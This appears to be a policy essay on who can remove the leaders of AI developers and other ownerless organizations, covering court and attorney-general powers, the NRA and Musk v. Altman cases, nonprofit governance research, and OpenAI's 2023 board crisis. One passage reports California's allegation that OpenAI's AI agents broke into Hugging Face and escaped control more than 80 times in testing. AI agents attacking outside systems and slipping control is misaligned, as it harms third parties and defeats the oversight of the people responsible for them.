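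In December 2025 Magnum, the ice cream business that Unilever had just spun off, set a nine-year limit on service for directors of Ben & Jerry's, which it owns. The limit made the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, ineligible to continue. Anthropic's management has no comparable power over the trustees, who choose one another and have no term limit. But the nominating committee of Anthropic's board, which includes Daniela Amodei, receives advance notice of new trustees, so its members can argue against a candidate before the trustees vote.

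## The view that courts and public officials should decide

A self-perpetuating board or a group of trustees can protect a bad leader for years, and the people who suffer usually have no way to intervene. Some would therefore let the state make the final decision. A judge could remove the leader at the request of a public official, or the official could do it directly.

A charity's property has to serve the public or some part of it, so the public loses when a leader misuses that property. But each person's share of the loss is tiny, and if everyone could sue, the charity would spend its money on lawyers. English law therefore gave the job of suing on the public's behalf to the Crown's attorney general, and American states gave it to their own attorneys general. According to Delaware News, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries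 are "all of humanity".

A court order also settles practical questions that a board vote may leave open, such as whom banks and employees should obey. They will usually follow a judge, and anyone who defies the order risks punishment for contempt. The removal therefore takes effect in practice about as soon as it is legally valid. The removal also has a fair claim to legitimacy, because the judge has no shares or salary at stake, has heard the leader's side and has to give reasons.

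### Who may sue

Standing is the right to bring a particular claim to court. For charities, most American states limit it to the attorney general, the charity's directors, its members if it has any, and a few people with a special interest, such as someone who will get property back if the charity breaks the terms attached to it.

Donors usually lack standing because they have given the money away. The Carl J. Herzog Foundation helped pay for nursing scholarships at the University of Bridgeport, which then closed its nursing program. The foundation sued over the use of its money, and in 1997 the Connecticut Supreme Court held that it could not sue because it had not kept a right to enforce the gift. Donors who attach conditions have a better chance of being allowed to sue. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor who had endowed a chair at UCLA on stated terms sue to enforce them. Even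 that donor was only enforcing a gift, and asking a court to replace the people in charge would go much further.

Some jurisdictions let more people sue without allowing everyone to. In California, the attorney general can grant a private person "relator" status, which allows them to bring a case that would otherwise belong to the state. In England, a person with an interest in a charity can sue with permission from either the charity regulator (the Charity Commission) or a judge.

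If the attorney general does nothing, these limits may leave nobody outside the organization able to act. But without them, a competitor could sue to remove the head of a rival laboratory and would gain from the disruption even if it lost.

### What courts and regulators can do

| Law | Who can start the process | Who decides | What they must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 5223 | A director, the attorney general or enough members (never more than 20) | A court | Dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty |
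| Delaware, section 225(c) | The corporation, or a shareholder or member on its behalf | The Court of Chancery | A felony conviction or earlier judgment for disloyalty, bad faith, and a threat of irreparable harm |
| New York nonprofit law | The attorney general or a tenth of the members, among others | A court | Cause |
| England and Wales, Charities Act | The Charity Commission | The Commission, subject to appeal | Misconduct or mismanagement, and a need to protect the charity |

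New York's law covers officers as well as directors. The California and Delaware sections cover only directors, so a court using either of them could remove Sam Altman from a board but not dismiss him as chief executive. California's section applies to charities incorporated in California, so it is unclear whether a judge could use it against the OpenAI Foundation, a Delaware corporation.

Delaware's section is the hardest to use because it requires two cases. Someone must first obtain a conviction or a judgment on the merits that the director was disloyal to the corporation. The corporation, or a shareholder or member acting for it, must then bring a second case and show that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm. The section doesn't let the attorney general apply. If the OpenAI Foundation's only members are still its directors, a single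 dissenting director could probably apply, but nobody outside the board could. Delaware's attorney general can sue directors for breaching their duties to a charity, and can ask the court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers, but revocation would end the whole organization.

The Charity Commission can act without going to court. Once it has opened a formal inquiry, it can suspend a trustee, officer or employee for up to a year, extendable to two, while it investigates. If it then removes a trustee, that person normally cannot serve as a trustee of any other charity. The leader can appeal to a tribunal.

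Final decisions still take time. In June 2022 the Commission opened an inquiry into the Captain Tom Foundation, a charity. It barred the foundation's former interim chief executive from running charities for ten years, but not until 2024, long after she had left the post. The power to suspend is probably more useful against a dangerous leader, because the Commission can use it before it finishes gathering proof.

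### The National Rifle Association

New York's case against the National Rifle Association (NRA) is the best-documented recent attempt by an American state to remove the head of a large nonprofit. The NRA has been a New York corporation since 1871, so the state's attorney general could act against it even though its headquarters are in Virginia. The attorney general, Letitia James, began investigating in 2019 and sued in August 2020. She accused the NRA's head, Wayne LaPierre, and other executives of spending its money on themselves and their associates, and asked the court to remove LaPierre and dissolve the organization.

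In January 2021 the NRA filed for bankruptcy in Texas and said it would reincorporate there. LaPierre had arranged the filing without telling most of his board. In May a federal judge dismissed the bankruptcy, finding that the NRA had filed to gain an advantage over New York's attorney general. In March 2022 the judge in the New York case, Joel Cohen, rejected the attorney general's request to dissolve the NRA but let the claims against the executives continue. The board re-elected LaPierre while the case was pending.

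LaPierre announced his resignation on January 5, 2024, three days before opening statements, and cited his health. On February 23 the jury found that he had breached his duties and cost the NRA $5.4 million. He had already repaid about $1 million, so he owed roughly $4.35 million. The jury also found that the NRA had mismanaged its assets and had omitted or misstated information in its official filings.

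In July 2024, after a second stage of the trial without a jury, Cohen barred LaPierre from any paid position at the NRA for ten years. He refused to appoint an outside monitor because he thought it would be slow, costly and disruptive, and could let the state intrude on an advocacy group's speech.

The court never removed LaPierre, because he left as the trial approached. He had been in office for three decades, so the trial probably hastened his departure, although his health may have been the real reason. He stayed in charge for more than three years after New York sued him. The suit came about two months after OpenAI released GPT-3, and by the verdict OpenAI had also released ChatGPT and GPT-4. A similar delay at an AI developer could leave a reckless leader in charge through several generations of models.

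The long process did produce strong proof. Jurors heard about six weeks of evidence, with witnesses under oath and open to cross-examination, and put a figure on the harm. The state had to show that its claims were more likely true than not, a lower standard than in a criminal trial. Its claims were also easier to prove because private flights and consulting contracts leave invoices. A claim that a chief executive recklessly released a model would depend on expert judgments about risk, and the chief executive would have experts too.

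Cohen's refusal to appoint a monitor suggests another limit of relying on courts, which may be more willing to punish an individual than to supervise an organization. A judge who removed an AI developer's leader would therefore probably let the same board that had protected that leader choose the successor.

### *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor who now owns a competing AI business, tried to remove OpenAI's leaders through a private lawsuit. In April 2026, three weeks before the trial, Musk (2026) wrote in *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies* that, if he won, he would ask the judge to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from their posts at the company. He would also ask the judge to give their profits to the charity and undo the company's restructuring.

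Musk argued that removal was a common remedy when a charity's leaders fail its mission. He cited a 2018 case in which a California court removed the directors of the Wounded Warriors Support Group after a jury verdict, and a 2013 case in which directors of Help Hospitalized Veterans lost their seats in a settlement. OpenAI (2026) replied three days later that California's attorney general had brought both cases. It argued that Musk could not ask for a director's removal under section 5223 because he was neither a director nor a member. The court had also dismissed his claims on the nonprofit's behalf, ruling that he lacked standing to bring them.

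Musk could still sue over his own donations. His lawyers said he did not want the damages and would give them to OpenAI's nonprofit. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told them to either drop the case or accept that any damages would go to Musk. When his lawyer told the jury in closing arguments that "we are not asking for money", she made the lawyer retract the statement. Musk therefore had to present his complaint that insiders had enriched themselves at a charity's expense as a claim for his own benefit.

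On May 18 the nine jurors took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, as reported in AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). On the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about time limits, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

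The court therefore did not decide whether Altman or Brockman had breached any duty, or whether either should lose his post. Former OpenAI directors testified about dismissing Altman in 2023, but the jurors never had to decide whom to believe. The verdict clears neither man of the accusations and could not serve as the earlier judgment that Delaware's section 225(c) requires. In a post quoted in Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk complained that the case had turned on a "calendar technicality". He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Even a successful appeal would probably lead only to another trial.

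Time limits protect people from a late removal that would disrupt arrangements they had relied on. OpenAI, for example, had taken billions of dollars from investors and restructured itself twice since Musk left in 2018. But outsiders often learn what a leader did only years later. California's attorney general generally has ten years to enforce a charitable trust, while Musk had two or three. The state could therefore still pursue some conduct that Musk raised too late, although it declined to join his suit in 2025.

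### The attorneys general and OpenAI

California and Delaware have already changed OpenAI's structure without going to court. OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI then dropped that part of the plan. This account comes from Jennings's department, which has reason to stress its influence, but the nonprofit did keep control.

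OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General requires members of the Foundation board's mission and strategy committee to be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company to be available every quarter. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations and its progress toward the mission. If it breaks the agreement, the state can go to the San Francisco Superior Court. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent.

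None of this gives California a say in who leads OpenAI. The required notice before any cut in the Class N rights protects the Foundation's power to replace the company's directors, but the state cannot use that power itself. The meetings may matter more, because officials can use them to ask the Foundation's directors why they still have confidence in the chief executive.

Relations have since worsened. In July 2026 Bracy and Aguilar reported that California, in reply to their coalition's public records request, had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. OpenAI had disclosed only the day before that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the investigation had probably begun over something else.

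In November Bonta sued over the break-in and other security incidents. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that last allegation is true, neither the regular meetings nor the power to demand documents had given the state a clear view of what was happening inside OpenAI.

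The suit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, which states use against all kinds of businesses. It names no individual leader as a defendant. A win could force OpenAI to change how it tests models, but removing a director would normally require a different kind of case.

Bonta sued the Foundation as well as the company. The Foundation's directors are supposed to judge whether Altman has managed these risks properly, but they must also defend the organization against the state. If they concluded that he had misled them and dismissed him for it, they could give California useful evidence, so they might prefer to wait until the case was over.

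Public officials have less influence over Anthropic's leadership. Anthropic is a business, and the trust that chooses most of its directors is not a charity, so no attorney general supervises them on behalf of charitable beneficiaries. A state could still sue Anthropic for breaking consumer or safety laws. A shareholder could ask a Delaware court to remove a disloyal director under section 225(c), but only after a court had ruled in an earlier case that the director was disloyal.

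### Staffing, politics and delay

Critics of this view can point out that American charity regulators have few staff, as *Members as Monitors* found. California and Delaware have more resources, and California can hire experts to review OpenAI's plans at the Foundation's expense. But the Foundation has to pay only for reviews of changes that require 21 days' notice. If officials wanted experts to examine how a chief executive had handled a safety test, the state would probably have to pay for them.

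Attorneys general are also politicians, elected by voters in California, Delaware and New York. As a candidate in 2018, James called the NRA a "terrorist organization", and the NRA later argued that her case was political retaliation. Cohen rejected that argument and the jury found misconduct, so an official's hostility doesn't make a case wrong. Courts are a decent safeguard against weak cases, but they help less with an official's choice of whom to investigate, and an investigation can do damage by itself. In a separate dispute in 2024, the US Supreme Court unanimously allowed the NRA to pursue a claim that New York's former financial regulator had pressured insurers and banks to cut ties with the NRA because of its views.

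An official may also be too friendly to the organization. California's agreement with OpenAI opens by praising the thousands of jobs and the tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state, and it requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters there, subject to its directors' duties. A governor's allies or a large employer's workers might object to a case that could drive the company away. Bonta's lawsuit is evidence that such concerns didn't stop him, although suing a company for penalties is easier than asking a court to remove the person who runs it. The headquarters requirement also has a better justification than local pride, because it makes it harder for OpenAI to escape its regulator by moving, as the NRA tried to do.

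Delay is the hardest objection to answer. The two cases that Musk cited were faster than the NRA's, each taking less than two years. But they involved charities far smaller than OpenAI, whose leaders could afford to fight for much longer. A leader may leave or settle before the end, as LaPierre did, but that helps only if it is safe to wait until a trial is close.

An American court can act sooner by issuing a temporary order while the case continues. The state must usually show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause serious harm, which is hard when the leader controls the records. A law that let a regulator suspend an AI developer's leader for a few weeks, with a quick hearing before a judge, would be closer to the English model. Officials could then collect documents and interview staff without the leader's interference. A mistaken suspension could still do lasting damage,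 because investors and researchers might leave before the hearing.

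## The view that removal needs people with money at stake

Judges, regulators and trustees without shares lose very little personally when a leader fails, and many economists think this is why failing leaders survive. Finding out whether a chief executive is any good takes time and money, and dismissing one makes enemies, so people rarely do either unless they gain from the result. The owners of an ordinary company do gain, but on this view an ownerless organization has nobody who gains enough to act.

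### The cost of watching a leader

Suppose replacing a weak chief executive would add $100 million to a company's value, and gathering the evidence and organizing the votes would cost $2 million. An investor with 5% of the shares would gain $5 million and has good reason to act. An investor with 1% would gain only $1 million and does better to wait for somebody else to pay. A charity's director would gain nothing. The argument therefore applies mainly to large owners, since thousands of small ones may be nearly as passive as a charity's board.

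The economists Fama and Jensen (1983) asked how organizations cope when decision-makers don't bear the financial consequences. Their answer was that managers propose and carry out decisions while others approve them and monitor the results. They thought this separation also helps nonprofits survive, so they saw some use in a charity's board. But according to Kessler and Wygal in *Non-Profit Hospital Governance, Conduct, and CEO Pay*, Fama and Jensen suggested that a nonprofit's managers should never sit on its board. The OpenAI Foundation and LawZero each have at least one manager on their board.

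Kessler and Wygal examined 1,744 American nonprofit hospitals between 2018 and 2022. Hospitals with the chief executive on the board charged higher prices, earned higher margins and paid the chief executive more. They also did somewhat less for low-income patients and performed somewhat better on quality. These are only associations, and a powerful chief executive might obtain both a board seat and a raise.

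Dent (2014) is much harsher, citing a consensus among experts that nonprofit governance is "generally abysmal" and that chief executives dominate their boards. This is expert opinion, but hospitals allow something closer to a measurement because nonprofit and for-profit ones do similar work. Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025), in *Control Without Ownership*, compared 21 large nonprofit hospital chains with 14 for-profit ones. The median outside director of a for-profit chain earned about $270,000 a year and held $594,000 of its stock, while outside directors of nonprofit chains typically earned nothing. Nonprofit boards averaged 19.8 members and for-profit boards 9.0, and fewer of the nonprofits' outside directors had ever worked in a hospital.

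Takeovers are also rarer among nonprofits. Hospital chains acquired 4.8% of the for-profit hospitals in the sample each year, and the rate for similar nonprofits was about two percentage points lower. No shares change hands when a nonprofit is acquired, but the acquirer's board takes control, and chief executives and directors often leave afterwards. State oversight of such deals, often through an attorney general's power to approve them, explained more than half of the gap. The officials who protect a charity's assets therefore also protect its managers from takeovers. Stricter rules also led some weak hospitals to close.

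### Dismissal for serving the mission

Owners may also remove a leader for doing the right thing. Suppose an AI developer's chief executive delays a model's release by six months for safety tests, which costs the company $1 billion in profit. The investor with 5% would gain $50 million from a replacement who released it without the delay, ten times the gain from replacing the weak leader.

Owners have some reason to remove a reckless leader, since a disaster could ruin the company, but they can lose only what they have invested. If a model caused $500 billion of damage and the company was worth $100 billion, other people would bear at least four-fifths of the loss.

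One theory of why nonprofits exist starts from a similar problem, which is that patients cannot easily judge the quality of their treatment. A hospital's owners can therefore profit by lowering quality, while a hospital that is barred from paying out profits has less reason to do so. Some of Lewellen and colleagues' figures fit this theory. After nonprofit hospitals became for-profit, their quality fell by about 0.13 on an index that averages deaths, readmissions and patient dissatisfaction, each measured in standard deviations. Profit margins did not clearly change. The fall in quality is modest, and the conversions may not have caused it, because hospitals that convert may already be in trouble.

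OpenAI's investors pressed for Altman's return in 2023, and its shareholders can now remove company directors by a two-thirds vote. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2025) uses OpenAI as an example of how investors can undermine a social mission. It argues that the law should put more weight on a nonprofit's independence from investors than on its independence from founders and donors. This is nearly the opposite of the view that removal needs people with money at stake.

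### Turnover at nonprofits

Nonprofits have no owners, yet their chief executives can lose their jobs over poor results. Brickley and Van Horn (2002), in *Managerial Incentives in Nonprofit Organizations*, studied a large sample of nonprofit hospitals from the early 1990s and found that chief executive turnover was significantly related to return on assets, a measure of profit. The relation appeared even stronger than at for-profit hospitals and other companies. Brickley and Van Horn found no evidence that the nonprofit hospitals gave chief executives explicit incentives to pursue altruistic work.

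In *Hospital Governance, Performance Objectives, and Organizational Form*, Eldenburg, Hermalin and colleagues (2001) studied several kinds of California hospitals. The published version covers 486 hospitals between 1980 and 1996. Chief executives left more often when performance was poor, administrative costs were high or the hospital provided a lot of unpaid care, but board members left more often when it provided little. The strength of these effects varied with the type of hospital, and the researchers concluded that different kinds of boards pursue different aims.

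Lewellen and colleagues have newer and more precise figures, from 2,003 nonprofit hospitals between 2000 and 2018. In the most profitable fifth, 10.8% of chief executives left in a given year, compared with 15.4% in the least profitable fifth. Deaths, readmissions and charity care made no significant difference to turnover, which averaged 12%, but a one-standard-deviation rise in patient dissatisfaction was associated with an increase of about two percentage points.

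The researchers counted all departures because public explanations often disguise a dismissal. Some people in both groups were retiring, so only the difference between the groups suggests how many left because of poor results. Lewellen and colleagues also conclude that turnover responds less to performance at nonprofits than at for-profits, which contradicts Brickley and Van Horn. The figures above cover only nonprofits, so they can't show which conclusion is right. Even if for-profit boards do react more strongly, nonprofits do sometimes remove their leaders.

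Financial pressure can partly substitute for an owner. Bertrand, Hallock and Arnould (2005), in *Does Managed Care Change the Management of Nonprofit Hospitals?*, followed about 1,500 nonprofit hospitals from 1992 to 1996. More top executives left after health maintenance organizations (insurers that try to hold down medical costs) became more common.

Hospitals, however, sell services and get only about 1% of their revenue from donations. NC State's *Reduced Performance Triggers Turnover for Nonprofit Executives* (2017) describes a study of 998 American nonprofits in the arts, health and human services, which are closer to ordinary charities. Those whose annual spending fell by 20% over three years were 50% more likely than the others to seek a new chief executive, so a 10% chance, for example, would become 15%. The researchers used spending to measure work on the mission, but a charity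 can spend heavily and achieve little. Their result may mostly show that boards react when money runs short.

### Companies owned by foundations

In Europe, foundations without owners control some very large businesses, including Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex (Eldar and Orberg). Hwang and Lund (2025) argue that businesses under nonprofit control can thrive without shareholders in charge.

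Using Danish data, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* that companies owned by foundations replace their managers less often than other companies and borrow less. A related working paper, *The Governance of Industrial Foundations* (2023), used Danish firms from 2003 to 2012 to test whether long-term ownership brings more continuity in management. The researchers see low turnover as a sign of patience. It could equally mean that nobody at the foundation wants an argument, and counting departures doesn't show which explanation is right. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in *Corrigendum* that nine foundations that own companies, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped pay for the project. This funding is a reason to be careful with the favorable interpretation, though it doesn't make the count wrong.

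How a foundation organizes itself may matter more than whether it has an owner. Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) describe foundation boards as potential "virtual owners", able to oversee a company much as an investor would. They found that companies performed better when the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's managers. The OpenAI Foundation has little such distance because most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

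### When fewer dismissals are better

A board that rarely dismisses leaders may still dismiss the right ones. *Governance and CEO Turnover* (Fisman, Khurana and colleagues, 2014) separates two kinds of protection that people often confuse. The first comes from a board that depends on the chief executive, and it protects bad leaders. The second comes from a board that is free to ignore shareholders, which protects good leaders when shareholders judge badly but protects bad leaders when shareholders judge well.

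In their model, a company's results depend on the leader's quality, the company's own characteristics and luck. The board can tell these apart, but shareholders may blame the leader for bad luck. Directors suffer personally when they dismiss a leader, and also when they defy shareholders. Suppose an average leader scores zero, and directors lose 3 points by dismissing a leader and 2 by defying shareholders. Without shareholder pressure, the board dismisses any leader who scores below −3. Under pressure, it dismisses anyone below −1 if shareholders want the leader out, but only those below −5 if shareholders want the leader to stay.

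| Leader's quality | Luck | Quality as shareholders see it | Board free of pressure | Board under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | +5 | +1 | Dismisses | Keeps |
| −2 | −3 | −5 | Keeps | Dismisses |

The board under pressure keeps the worse leader and dismisses the better one. If shareholders could judge the leaders' quality accurately, they would want both out, and their pressure would improve the board's decisions.

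There is good evidence that boards punish chief executives for industry downturns they don't control. According to *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, a fall in industry performance from the 75th to the 25th percentile raises the chance of a forced departure by about 50%.

Fisman and colleagues tested their model on 1,304 apparent dismissals at large American companies between 1994 and 2007. Companies seldom admit to firing a chief executive, so the researchers counted a departure as a dismissal if the executive left before 60, for a reason other than death, and did not later lead another company in the data. They measured a board's insulation by counting how many of 24 protections against takeovers and shareholder pressure the company had.

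Profits held up better before a leader's dismissal at companies with more insulated boards. At companies with about 2.7 more protections, the change in return on assets before the dismissal was 0.27 percentage points better, and the recovery over the following two years was more than 0.3 points stronger. If insulation only protected bad leaders, these boards would have waited for terrible results before dismissing anyone. Leaders whom insulated boards kept despite poor visible results also tended to do better later, though the evidence for this was weaker.

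These effects are small, and the researchers accept that insulation is bad for companies on average. The benefit for dismissal decisions was clearest where boards had more independent directors or the chief executive was fairly new. An ownerless board is already free from shareholders, so its independence from the leader matters most. A self-perpetuating board whose members the leader recruited is protected from outsiders but lacks that independence.

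### The Novo Nordisk Foundation in 2025

The Danish company Novo Nordisk makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which nobody owns, holds 77% of the company's votes and about 28% of its capital. In 2025 the company's shares slumped as it fell behind its American rival Eli Lilly, and within about six months both its chief executive and most of its board had left.

- In May the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. The Foundation had opened talks with the company, and its chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, joined the company's board as an observer, as reported in Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*.
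- In August Mike Doustdar took over as chief executive.
- On October 21 the company said that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors would step down after a dispute with the Foundation over the pace of change (BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported the announcement).
- On November 14 a shareholder meeting elected Sørensen as chair.

The chief executive therefore left first, and most of the board that had replaced him followed. Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors* explains that the directors wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity, while the Foundation wanted a wider change. Lund told shareholders that the two sides could not reach "a common understanding". The contest over the board took 24 days from announcement to vote.

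The shares fell about 3% early on the day after the announcement, and analysts at Barclays were "somewhat surprised" by the timing and scale, according to Reuters. Some shareholders protested over governance at the November meeting, but minority shareholders together had only 23% of the votes.

The case is strong evidence that a foundation without owners can replace leaders, and much faster than New York's attorney general could at the National Rifle Association. It is weaker evidence that such a foundation does it well. Sørensen ran the company himself until 2016 and now chairs both the company and the Foundation that oversees it, which removes much of the distance between the two that Hansmann and Thomsen found useful. The company's other shareholders can't vote him out if he is wrong about the company.

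A charity with no business income would have found all this harder. The Novo Nordisk Foundation draws income from the company and can follow its share price daily. When the shares slump, the foundation has less to give away, even if its directors lose no money themselves. It also has enough votes to act when it sees a problem. The Allen Institute for AI has no share price to watch, and its clearest financial warning would be a major funder cutting its support.

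The OpenAI Foundation has a large stake in OpenAI and controls its board, so it has both a financial reason to remove a leader and the power to do so. Anthropic's trustees have votes but no financial interest. The Foundation would probably be quicker to remove a leader who loses money, and the trustees more patient with one who gives up money for safety.

### A mission without an agreed measure

None of these studies covers an AI developer. The main problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that most of them judge leaders by profit or spending. Hospitals also have published death and readmission rates, which the government adjusts for how ill the patients were, but those rates had no clear effect on who kept the top job. If boards don't act on measures this detailed, they seem unlikely to act on vaguer ones.

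An AI developer's directors may disagree about what counts as success. One OpenAI director could see the early release of a powerful model as a benefit to humanity, while another could see it as a reason to dismiss the leader. A year without a disaster is also weak evidence of careful leadership, because a careless leader could have been lucky. In Fisman and colleagues' model, the board can judge the leader's quality better than shareholders can, but directors may still be guessing about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

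Counting safety incidents would be of limited help. California alleges 80 or more losses of control at OpenAI. A rival that reported five might be safer, or it might test less and keep worse records. If boards began dismissing leaders over high counts, the next leaders would have a reason to look less hard for incidents.

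## Whether a lawful removal can hold without the staff: OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. Within five days he was on his way back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. As far as anyone has shown, the directors had the legal power to dismiss him, so the episode is the best available test of whether a valid removal can take effect when the staff reject it. Studies of executive turnover are less useful here because they treat a dismissal as finished once the chief executive has gone.

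The first accounts relied heavily on anonymous sources. Several of the people involved have since testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and their testimony changes some important parts of the story.

### The five days

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, and Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were outside directors. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025. He waited until several directors had left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He then sent the outside directors, at their request, a 52-page memo in a disappearing email. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

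Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reports that on Thursday, November 16, a day before the usual date given for the dismissal, all four critics signed the document ending Altman's employment. The document named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. If OpenAI's 2016 bylaws still applied, the four could remove Altman and Brockman from the board and dismiss Altman by signature alone, as in the earlier example of a board of six.

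On Friday the directors told Altman of his removal and published a short statement. They wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (The Verge, 2026) and that they no longer had confidence in him, but they gave no example. Brockman lost his board seat and could have stayed as president, but he resigned the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had about a minute's warning, according to Neuron Makers.

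Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. Sutskever confirmed this exchange under oath and thought she had put it even more directly. He also testified that the directors had discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it, but the other directors were much more open to it. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

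By Sunday, Murati was working to bring Altman back. Field describes 78 text messages the two exchanged between that evening and Monday morning. When Altman asked whether things were going well or badly, Murati answered, "Sam this is very bad." The directors were about to replace her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became the second interim chief executive in three days. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft.

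The staff letter became public on Monday. The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* shows that by 6:49 a.m. Pacific time the outlet had published a story about employees threatening to quit unless the board resigned. The signers wrote that the directors' conduct had "undermined our mission and company". They demanded that Altman and Brockman be reinstated and said they might otherwise join Microsoft. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Field puts the number above 750.

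Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. The old directors did not concede everything. D'Angelo kept his seat, neither Altman nor Brockman regained his at first, and the new board hired a law firm to investigate what had happened.

### What each group controlled

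The directors kept their legal power until they gave it up. After they removed Altman and Brockman, the board had four members, so D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were still a majority when Sutskever changed sides. Nobody inside OpenAI could vote them out. David Schizer, whose test of a good overseer appeared earlier, testified in 2026 as Musk's paid expert. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports his opinion that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive if it decides that person is not advancing the mission.

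The employees could refuse to work. They knew how to train the models and keep them running, and California does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A mass departure would normally be slow and expensive for everyone, because the employees could not take the models or the computers with them.

Microsoft could largely solve that problem. OpenAI ran its models in Microsoft's data centers, and Microsoft's contracts gave it broad rights to use OpenAI's technology. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it could offer the staff jobs. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that within 24 hours Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and large numbers of their colleagues.

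This offer weakened the directors' position more than the resignations alone would have. A director who feared reckless AI development might have accepted the collapse of OpenAI, as Toner's remark suggests, if the work would stop or slow down. But if the employees moved to Microsoft, most of the same people would continue the same research at a company with no charity above it. The directors would still control the nonprofit, but it would have lost most of what it was supposed to oversee. Even a director who still thought Altman should go could therefore reasonably give in to serve the mission.

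*Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said that Microsoft had tried to stabilize OpenAI. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said that Nadella had been instrumental in bringing Altman back and in choosing the new board. In the text messages, Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected a board that D'Angelo was proposing, which supports part of Toberoff's account. Altman was not a neutral witness, but he had no obvious reason to mislead an ally about this during the negotiations.

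Nadella also had commercial reasons to act. He testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News. Microsoft would keep access to them whether they returned to OpenAI or joined Microsoft, so it could support either outcome. After the talks with Anthropic failed, the directors had no comparable alternative.

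The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging a sale in which investors would buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's Firing* (2025), which summarizes a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that nearly 800 employees stood to profit. The directors did not control whether investors would still buy if Altman was gone. The sale went ahead after he returned.

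### Why Sutskever and Murati changed sides

Lawyers read Sutskever a passage from a *Wall Street Journal* article claiming that he had expected employees to cheer. He said that he "had not expected them to cheer" but had not expected them to feel strongly either way. He was therefore unprepared when nearly the whole company opposed him.

At the trial, Observer reports, he explained his reversal as an attempt to save OpenAI. "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he said, calling the move a "Hail Mary". He had come to regret his part in the dismissal, but he did not withdraw his memo. When a lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of one accusation, about safety review, he said no, and that he had instead learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". His support for Altman's return is therefore evidence of what he thought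 would happen to the company, not of whether he thought Altman was honest.

Trial testimony suggests that Murati played a larger part in Altman's dismissal than was apparent in November 2023, when she appeared to be a loyal deputy whom the board had promoted without much thought. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo had come from her. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Murati had also listed complaints about Altman's management in a September 2022 document, more than a year before the dismissal, and apparently gave it to him directly.

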